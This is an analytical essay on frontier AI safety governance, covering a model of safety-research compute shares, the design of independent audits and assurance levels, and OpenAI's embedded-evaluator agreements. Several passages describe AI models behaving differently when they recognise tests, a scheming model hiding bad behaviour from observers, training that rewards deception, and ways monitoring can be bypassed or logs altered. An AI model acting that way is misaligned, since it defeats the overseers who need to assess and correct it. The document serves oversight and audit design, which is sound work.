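A small share of a frontier developer's compute would exceed any of these gifts. One per cent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was about 11,900 H100-equivalents, five times the number that Nvidia's pledge would keep running at $2.50 an hour each.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. The proposal combines these with limits on the model a developer may use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk. Such proposals raise the question of whether additional compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026) considers this question in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

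Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one developer during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI surpasses top human experts. The developer initially uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. With those shares, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

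The risk at any moment, called the hazard, is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *h* is the monthly risk of having a model that capable, *k* is the risk from each further gain in capability, and speed is the rate of those gains. *S* is the accumulated safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in it halves all later hazard. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

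If the compute comes from customers' share, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new capability arrives, but the world is also exposed to each model for longer. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that is freed from capability research when the period ends.

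Gan compares two sources of extra safety compute by how much hazard each removes per unit of lost customer service. Taking compute from customers removes 0.084. Taking it from capability research removes 0.062 if customers can later use all the compute that this research releases, and 0.111 if they can use none of it. The two sources are equal if customers end up with 63.5 per cent of the developer's compute after the takeoff period. If customers end up with more than that, taking the extra compute from them loses less service for the same reduction in hazard, but if they end up with less, capability research should contribute too.

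The 63.5 per cent threshold applies when customers lose services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the period. If shares of compute stay constant throughout, that loss corresponds to cutting customers' share from 45 to 35.2 per cent and raising safety research's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent. Concentrating the safety research early reduces risk more, because early knowledge lowers all the risk that follows. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent.

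This is a fall in total hazard of about half, from 1.39 to 0.71. When Gan starts from a probability of 25 per cent instead, it falls to 14 per cent, which also roughly halves the hazard. Both starting probabilities are inputs, so the model isn't evidence for either. It estimates how far extra safety compute would reduce the chosen probability, under the following assumptions.

- The 75 per cent probability and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. They are judgements, and Gan does not present them as estimates.
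- A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at 5 per cent of compute, would lower the probability to 40 per cent. This means that one year of fairly modest safety work removes about 63 per cent of the total hazard.
- Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about 36 per cent.
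- Safety knowledge stays just as useful when models become more capable, and the danger ends with the takeoff period.
- Compute doubles every six months. A regulator can see how the developer uses it and enforce the shares, and the only allowance for rivals is a limit of 12 months on any delay.

The 51 per cent figure depends most on the assumption about the pause, which determines how quickly safety research reduces risk. Nobody has measured that rate for systems of this kind. If knowledge from today's models helped little with much stronger ones, the same compute would reduce risk less.

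The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research also depends on how the developer uses its compute now. When capability research takes more than about 64 per cent, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use all the compute it frees up. Gan cites a frontier developer's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. But the figures Gan lists for Anthropic put paying customers' share of compute spending at 27 to 38 per cent at most. At the top of that range, research would fall just short of 64 per cent. A regulator would need better accounts before deciding which use should give up compute.

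If customers made a larger sacrifice, giving up 34.5 per cent of their services, taking compute from capability research would also involve a smaller loss, however much compute customers could use later. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers could also shift the burden to capability research. For example, a minimum of 40 per cent would rule out the 35.2 per cent in Gan's calculation, and any further safety compute would have to come from capability research.

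### Writing a share that works

A pledge to provide a percentage of a company's compute means little unless it specifies the total being measured. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Even if OpenAI had kept providing that amount, it would have been only 2.5 per cent of the company's compute after three years if the total had doubled annually. Pledging a share of current compute, and reporting it every quarter, avoids this problem.

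Gan also cites a call by Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Those budgets exclude the compute that serves customers, so safety's share could be much less than a third of all compute. Anthropic's safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026. If serving customers took a third of all its compute that week, safety work used about 4 per cent of the total.

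Enforcement is harder than measurement. Cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or serves users, but a developer could meet its share by labelling product reliability work as safety research. If the research were transparent, as the AI Futures Project proposes, outsiders could at least dispute the label.

Gan models safety research as a single activity inside the developer, so the model can't be used to work out how much compute outsiders should get. A government could reserve part of the compute required for safety research for them. If Anthropic had to give 5 per cent of its compute to safety research and a tenth of that to outside researchers, the outsiders would have had about 6,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The compute could stay on the developer's servers, next to the closed models that universities cannot host. The outsiders would then need terms that stop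 the developer from watching or choosing their experiments. Assessors need the same protection when the company they are assessing covers their compute costs.

### Limiting a donor's influence

The main objection to accepting compute from companies is that donors shape what researchers study, which they can do without interfering in any experiment. A list of suggested topics attracts some researchers and puts off others, and those who hope for another award may avoid work that would embarrass the supplier. For instance, someone studying whether governments should monitor chips to enforce limits on AI training might hesitate to ask a chip maker for compute.

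It is too early to know whether Nvidia's pledge will have this effect, since no researcher has received any of the compute. The topics it covers, including secure agents and the security of open models, are important and also useful to Nvidia's business. Public funders steer research too, and AIRR's reviewers favour the government's priorities. But a company, unlike a public funder, may lose money because of a finding, which is a reason to keep it out of the selection process. The same risk is only a weak argument for turning down 20 million GPU-hours a year.

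An independent panel can take over the selection. The universities or a research council should appoint its members for fixed terms, and the donor should have no seat or veto. The panel should see every eligible application, because staff who filter them first can remove an awkward project before any outsider reads it. If a company ran a process like Foresight's, in which only strong submissions reach the technical advisers, it would need a check, such as having the panel read a random sample of the rejected applications.

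A panel can only choose from the projects that researchers propose. The contract should therefore reserve some of the compute, perhaps a quarter, for topics outside the donor's list, and the call for applications should state that criticism of the donor is eligible. Researchers should be free to use other companies' software. To pay the bill, the donor needs to know how many hours the projects used, but not their names or code.

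Even a good panel has no power over renewal, so if a donor can stop after any year, the panel and the researchers both have reason to please it. Nvidia could largely remove that pressure by committing to all five years at the start and agreeing to give two years' notice of whether it will continue. A facility can also protect itself by taking no more than half its compute from any one company. The rest could come from machines it owns, public allocations or a competing chip maker. Dina reports that AMD pledged up to £2 billion to the UK in June, partly as direct stakes in start-ups, so Nvidia is not the only company looking for British partners.

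The funders could also measure the donation's influence on research topics. The panel would publish the topics of all applications and awards, with the hours given to each. An outside reviewer could then compare changes in research topics at BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial with those at similar groups without Nvidia's compute. If work on agents grew much faster at the three recipients, the donation probably redirected their research. To judge whether that was a loss, the reviewer would need to look at what the recipients had stopped studying.

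## Planning and carrying out an audit of an AI developer

An auditor who has enough compute and access still has to decide what to check and how thoroughly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

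*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, sets out a detailed plan for auditing AI developers. The plan draws on financial auditing, aviation safety and other fields, but much of it is untested in AI. Brundage, the lead author, also launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. He says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the group plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

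### Choosing the claims and the standard

Companies often word their safety claims too vaguely to check. Suppose a developer says, "our monitoring covers all internal use of the model". Internal use could mean employees chatting with the model, agents writing code overnight, or a research team running its own experimental copy.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an auditor can check a claim only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The developer's claim could then become: "From 1 to 31 October 2026, every request that employees or agents inside the company sent to any version of the model passed through version 4 of our monitoring system." The records would be the safety team's log from the monitoring system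 and the infrastructure team's log from the servers that run the model.

Zhao's rule allows three verdicts. The evidence contradicts the claim if even one request is confirmed to have bypassed the monitor. It supports the claim if the records cover every request and each one went through the monitor. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

A true claim can still describe a poor practice. If the monitor covers every request but nobody reads its alerts, the claim is true but the company is no safer. The audit therefore needs a standard for judging the practice itself. Brundage and colleagues would draw this standard from the company's own policies, the law, international standards and good industry practice, and have experts fill the gaps. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little of what it must contain, so an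 auditor who checks only whether a company follows its policy could approve one whose policy is weak.

### Setting the scope

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk. The table gives an example of each and shows how far existing rules cover it. The state laws in the table are California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Risk category | Example | Company policies | State laws | EU code of practice |
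|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | A rival steals a model's weights | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly | No | Partly |

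An auditor who used only the two state laws as the standard would miss the last category. Brundage and colleagues checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, and it covered every case that involved frontier AI and serious harm. They leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

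They also want the auditor to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of the company's risks. This can happen in several ways:

- The auditor tests the public model, while employees use an unreleased one with fewer restrictions.
- The company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit, so the same weights become more dangerous.
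- The model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but assists with them when an agent breaks the task into many small steps.
- The public service is well protected, but a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded research cluster and run them without any safeguards.

The auditor examines the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware records can help reveal secret training runs, because even those need chips. Governance records show who can approve a release and whether anyone has overruled the safety team. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that some researchers distinguish "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits". This plan combines the two.

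There is little practical experience of auditing how the parts of an AI system work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of such audits, found that over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals. Most of the audits had no independent external auditor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The next decision is how much confidence the audit should provide. Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) adds access and checks to those of the level below, so the auditor takes less on trust.

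| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor may conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Most of the company's statements | One system has no glaring problems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
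| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, any process or member of staff | The monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The claim is very likely true of the whole company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Nobody has found an unknown way round the checks | The claim holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

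The two lower levels can reveal mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to expose deliberate fraud. The two higher levels are meant to catch deception. Brundage and colleagues connect AAL-4 with arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, because auditors can already do it and it provides more evidence than a company's own assessment. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. But AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards, and the auditor's conclusion covers little beyond one system.

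Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The newest systems are the least understood, so errors in auditing them could do more harm. "Leading" might mean any company that has produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. AAL-2 first required agreed methods and ways to protect trade secrets, which Brundage and colleagues thought possible by mid-2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people at a company still understand the research that its AI does, and suggests that AAL-2 would give auditors enough time and access to do this.

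Cost is a weak argument for stopping at AAL-1. Auditing all 19 notable models that OpenAI released in 2025 at AAL-1 would cost a total of between $5.7 million and $11.4 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.02 per cent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

The obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are mainly technical. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, for three reasons:

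- An auditor at these levels must show that the company has left nothing important out. That is hard when someone can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry the weights away on a portable drive.
- The findings must stay current, which requires automatic monitoring that does not yet exist for most of what matters.
- The records that would prove a claim are often ones that a rival would like to steal. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

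They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers, governments and philanthropists invested heavily and soon.

### One claim at each level

The claim about monitoring shows what each level adds. All the numbers in this example are invented, except where they come from earlier estimates.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads a description of the monitoring system, interviews the person in charge of it and sends 300 test requests through the company's main internal chat tool. If all 300 appear in the monitor's log, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of requests sent this way. The auditor relies on the company's word that employees and agents have no other way to reach the model.

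At AAL-2, the auditor picks 3,000 requests at random from the server log and looks for each in the monitor's log. If all of them are there, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the requests on those servers went unmonitored. With 40 million requests in October, that could still be up to 40,000 unmonitored requests. The auditor also compares the list of servers with the company's records of who uses which chips. If a research team ran the model without the monitor on a cluster missing from the list, the claim is false even if every sampled request was in the monitor's log.

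Because both logs come from the company, an auditor working at AAL-2 has to assume that the company is not deceiving them. Zhao explains the problem with two histories that produce the same log. In one, every action followed the policy, while in the other, one action broke it and left no entry. An auditor with only that log cannot tell which one happened.

A digital signature does not solve this, because it protects the entries in a log but cannot show whether any are missing. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced a total of 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an agent's own software. A chain of digital fingerprints linking the log's entries exposed none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

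At AAL-3, the auditor has full logs instead of samples, matches them continuously and may inspect any cluster. The auditor also tries to account for all of the company's compute. If a company has 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly Anthropic's total at the end of 2025, and the auditor can account for 99.9 per cent of them from the records, the 1,200 left unaccounted for are enough to run 48 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The auditor can therefore rule out only unmonitored use above an agreed size.

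At AAL-4, the chips produce records that the company cannot secretly change. Several audit teams make unannounced visits, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden machines. The auditor can then conclude that the monitor covered all internal use, even if the company had tried to hide some of it. A small risk remains that someone has found a new way to defeat the checks.

### Agreeing access and gathering evidence

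The contract should list the systems, records and people the auditor may examine, and name someone who can settle disputes quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers of models with "systemic risks" should give outside evaluators free access. But Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not explain what appropriate access means in practice, so the developer and auditor have to define it themselves.

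Auditors need to talk to staff as well as read documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. In the monitoring example, an engineer might mention that one team avoids the monitor because it slows down their work, which the auditor probably would not find in a policy document.

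The auditor should choose which records to sample and which people to interview. If the company chooses, it can leave out any that would reflect badly on it without lying. If the company refuses a request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields do.

Companies can protect their secrets by giving auditors monitored laptops, having them work on site or dividing sensitive material among several teams. Tests of dangerous abilities need further rules. After incidents in outside cybersecurity tests of its models, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, isolates them, handles login details and decides when to stop them. The company and its auditors should also agree on whom to call if something escapes.

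### Testing the company's safeguards

A monitor with full coverage can still miss every incident. To measure its detection rate, the auditor could plant 100 incidents, such as an agent copying private files to an outside server, and count how many trigger an alert. If 70 do, the true rate for incidents of this kind is probably between 60 and 78 per cent. The auditor should also check whether a person responded to each alert, and how quickly.

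At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and then attacks the safeguards with methods the company did not suggest. Testing the model with its safeguards switched off shows how much damage it could do if they failed. The auditor should also confirm that the model under test is the one people use.

The methods and pass marks should be in writing before there are any results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to define in advance their purpose, exactly what they are measuring and the test procedure, and to record any later changes. The guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and most of the special problems of testing agents, so an auditor would need other methods for the monitoring claim.

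The company should promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's private tests. Otherwise its next model could do well just because it was trained on the questions. Auditors can include distinctive made-up text in the tests and later check a new model for signs that it was trained on that text.

AI tools can do much of the searching, but they should not be closely related to the audited system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit by the weakest of three elements: the auditor's independence, the separation between the auditor's AI and the audited system, and the quality of the evidence. An audit that relied on one Claude model to judge another would probably get the lowest grade, even with excellent records. The proposal also requires a named person to issue the final opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

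### Correcting errors and reporting

The auditor should show the company a draft of the report, because auditors make mistakes. For example, the auditor might write that six of 3,000 requests bypassed the monitor. If the company shows that those requests passed through a backup monitor whose log the auditor had not seen, the auditor should check that log and correct the draft. But if the company only argues that six requests are too few to matter, the auditor should keep the finding and print the company's response beside it.

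A fixed deadline, perhaps ten working days, prevents the company from using this stage to delay the report. The auditor should record every change the company requested and how each request was resolved. Reuters reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over what outside evaluators published, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*. A developer, like a supplier of compute, should be able to have trade secrets removed but not to veto the findings.

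Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds details to report for any tests: which system the evaluators tested, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. With these details, a reader can tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limited abilities or inadequate testing.

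The company's board and, where appropriate, its regulator receive the full report. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair. The summary should state what the auditor took on trust as prominently as the conclusion. Financial auditors have long struggled with the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud, and readers could easily make the same mistake about an AAL-1 report.

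### When the findings expire

A finding that the monitor covered every request in October remains true of that month, but it may not describe the company's current practice. The audit report should therefore list the conditions behind each finding, such as the version of the monitor and the list of servers. If the company adds a cluster or replaces the monitor, the finding should not be treated as current until the auditor has checked the change.

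How often to repeat a check depends on how fast its subject changes:

- **Governance and security practices** change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough.
- **New training runs, releases and serious incidents** call for a review when they happen.
- **Filters, tools and system instructions** can change on any day, and only automatic monitoring can keep up with them.

Auditors should report their findings about models separately from those about the organisation, because a new model release can make some test results out of date without changing how the board handles a safety warning. After a release, the auditor can repeat the model tests and keep the findings about the organisation.

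There is no agreement on how large a change must be before a finding lapses. The contract can name changes that trigger a check, such as a new model, tool or group of users. If every minor update triggered one, the auditor would have no time to check the important updates. The contract can also set a final expiry date in case the company fails to report a change.

### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower role for outsiders

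The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, expects less of outside assessors. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions and explicitly leaves out broader auditing and checks on legal compliance.

In confirmation, an assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or examining the argument that the model is safe. Repeating tests is expensive, and a model's answers vary from run to run. A review of the methods may miss mistakes in how the developer carried them out. A safety argument describes how the safeguards should work, which may differ from how they behave under attack.

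To test robustness, the assessor uses different methods from the developer's, including attempts to break the safeguards. This can expose problems the developer never thought to look for. But the results depend heavily on the assessor's skill, and few people combine expertise in AI testing with deep knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. For example, a biologist might help design a test that the company then runs. This can improve the company's work, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust the results, since the biologist is working as part of the company's team.

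All three functions could improve the monitoring system in the example. One assessor could check how the company measured its detection rate, another could try to evade the monitor, and a third could help design better alerts. But an assessor hired for one of these jobs would probably not look for the research team's unlisted cluster. The developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the work should go, and the Forum advises giving assessors only the information they need. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessment in a similarly narrow way.

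Narrow assessments are quicker and can be enough to answer a specific question, such as whether a model's score on a biology test is correct. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below any dangerous threshold. But a company should not present a narrow assessment as evidence that its overall safety practices are sound.

### Signs of a weak audit

A scope chosen by the company is one warning sign. Readers should check whether the report lists what was excluded, explains each exclusion, and states who proposed it. If the report covers only the public product and does not mention internal models, the auditor may never have been free to ask about them. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a member of Apollo Research, one of the groups assessing OpenAI from inside the company, complained that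 OpenAI had limited the group's work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

An audit can also become a checklist, with a report that cites policies, training certificates and signed statements but describes no test the auditor ran and no record the auditor traced from start to finish. Another sign is that every item passes. The auditor can avoid this by choosing a few important safeguards and trying to make them fail. For the monitoring claim, the auditor would read the rule that all requests go through the monitor, and also send requests from an unusual machine or outside working hours.

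Some audit reports describe a model that the company has since replaced. Readers cannot tell this from the product name alone, because a company can change the model and keep the name. The report should give the exact model version, the dates of the tests, and the filters and tools in place during them, and readers should compare these with what the company offers now. If the company cannot say what has changed since the audit, readers should treat the results as applying only to the system that was tested.

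The hardest failure to spot is a model behaving differently when someone tests it. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. In August 2026 it reported that the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, as Krywko describes, though the effect was small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning does not, so an auditor cannot assume a model is unaware of a test just because its reasoning never mentions one.

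Chiodo's remedy is to sample the model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor can combine tests with records of real use by giving the model tasks copied from those records and comparing its behaviour with the originals. If the two differ, the auditor should report by how much and rely less on the other test results. Even if they match, the model may still behave differently in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few real records for comparison.

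## Agreeing terms for auditors who work inside a company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups for this kind of work. Embedded evaluators can study models before release and see how employees use them. But the company controls the building, the computers and most of the people evaluators need to talk to, so the contract largely determines what evaluators can find out and publish.

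### Why evaluators want access before release

Outside evaluators have usually received models shortly before public release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model come too late. A model can do serious harm inside the company before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a test of the model alone doesn't examine those. According to Apollo, testing the final model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

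Models also increasingly recognise tests. In Apollo Research's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models but mentioned more often that someone might be testing it. In one case it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo was therefore less confident that the low rate of misbehaviour reflected how Argon normally acts.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains what evaluators might learn from a model's training about scheming, in which the model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can pass every test of its final version if it avoids visibly bad actions while people are watching and its reasoning is too obscure for them to predict what it would do unobserved. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, might still lack at least one of these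 properties.

Apollo thinks scheming is likely much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain. Nobody has yet found a model that schemes in this full sense outside an experiment, so the argument can't be checked against a real case.

The developer's corrections can also hide a problem. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning during training and respond by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning. If they do this often enough, the final model may look safe because training has removed the warning signs. An evaluator who sees only the final model cannot know how many corrections the developer made.

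Apollo describes three levels of access to a training run:

- **Checkpoint tests** let the evaluator question saved copies of the model. The developer can run the tests itself and return the transcripts, but the evaluator then can't immediately follow up a surprising answer.
- **Data inspections** cover the examples and tasks used in training, the rewards, and records of what the model did to earn them.
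- **Process reviews** cover the developer's log of what went wrong during training and what it changed in response.

The risk to trade secrets depends on the kind of information. Transcripts are mainly valuable to a rival in bulk, so the developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much text leaves those machines. An idea about the model's design may fit into two sentences, which an evaluator can't forget after reading, so the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Unlike a last-minute test, this work can happen while the model is still in training, so it need not delay the release.

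*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, proposes combining access to systems with interviews and internal documents. An evaluator could then read a policy on monitoring, ask an engineer how it works in practice and try to get round the monitor. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. They should cover at least how the company monitors AI agents inside it, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend.

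### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, in August 2026, was a small early version of this kind of work. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model. OpenAI could also remove passages from their findings before publication.

Six days of work by three people may be enough to check a company's account of an incident against its records. But the researchers had no right to pursue an eighth question if the records suggested one, and they could not test an explanation by changing the model's instructions and running it again.

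### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to calls for embedding from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

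"Employee-level access" is too vague for a contract because a salesperson may be unable to open any training records, while someone on the safety team may see unreleased models and the alerts from every monitor. The letter therefore calls for the access that senior employees have when they carry out similar risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. A contract can name a particular job at the company and list the systems that someone in that job can use.

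Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo wants each assessment to start from the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or disprove.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September, take a similar approach. They define a safety case as a structured argument, built from specific claims, that the company is managing a risk adequately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether the training rewards deception. The principles give developers time to fix problems before publication, which makes sense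 for a security flaw that an attacker could use. But without a deadline, a developer could use the same rule to delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November. The table combines the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. METR's policy on payment comes from its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out general protocols for disputes and publication, which the table calls the "general protocol".

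| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Model internals during training |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear; a second assessment is provisionally agreed | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
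| Staff | Six people | Unclear | People whom OpenAI has approved | Interpretability researchers |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; some staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Model internals |
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's usual policy | None | Unclear |
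| Compute | OpenAI provides it | Companies usually give METR tokens | OpenAI pays | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | General protocol | Intellectual property and other non-public information | General protocol |
| Publication | Two public reports | General protocol | A public report on released models only; the full report goes to a board committee | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
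| Disputes | General protocol | General protocol | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board committee | General protocol |

Apollo's pilot is large compared with earlier outside work. Six people working full-time for four months would provide about 510 working days, roughly 28 times as many as the Hugging Face investigation had. Apollo will examine four claims, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says every developer must be able to make:

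1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim, but proving it is very hard. If Apollo checked 100,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempt, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 3 in 100,000. At 40 million requests a month, the invented figure used earlier for a company's internal monitoring, that would still allow up to 1,200 attempts a month. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it saw.

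METR's first assessment has a narrower subject: one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can therefore pursue unexpected findings, which the investigators in August had little freedom to do.

Transluce's six weeks include Christmas and the New Year, when many OpenAI employees may be away. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the details are not settled.

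Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an assessment. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz likens the work to contracting and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public has less reason to rely on Goodfire's findings as independent evidence.

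### Redaction, attestation and talking to staff

The right to describe their own working conditions is a clear gain for the evaluators. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its earlier contracts with outside testers, which required the company's written approval for publications. Under one excerpt, the outputs of unreleased models were confidential, and under another, so were the terms of the contract. A tester bound by these terms could not freely explain what OpenAI had prevented it from doing. Under the new agreements, Apollo and Transluce can publicly explain the limits on their work and how those limits affected their conclusions.

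OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Suppose Apollo concludes that one training task rewarded deception, and OpenAI has it remove the task's description to protect a trade secret. Apollo can publish the conclusion and state that readers cannot check it because the evidence was removed. Readers then have to decide how far to trust Apollo, which is better than not hearing the conclusion but worse than seeing the evidence.

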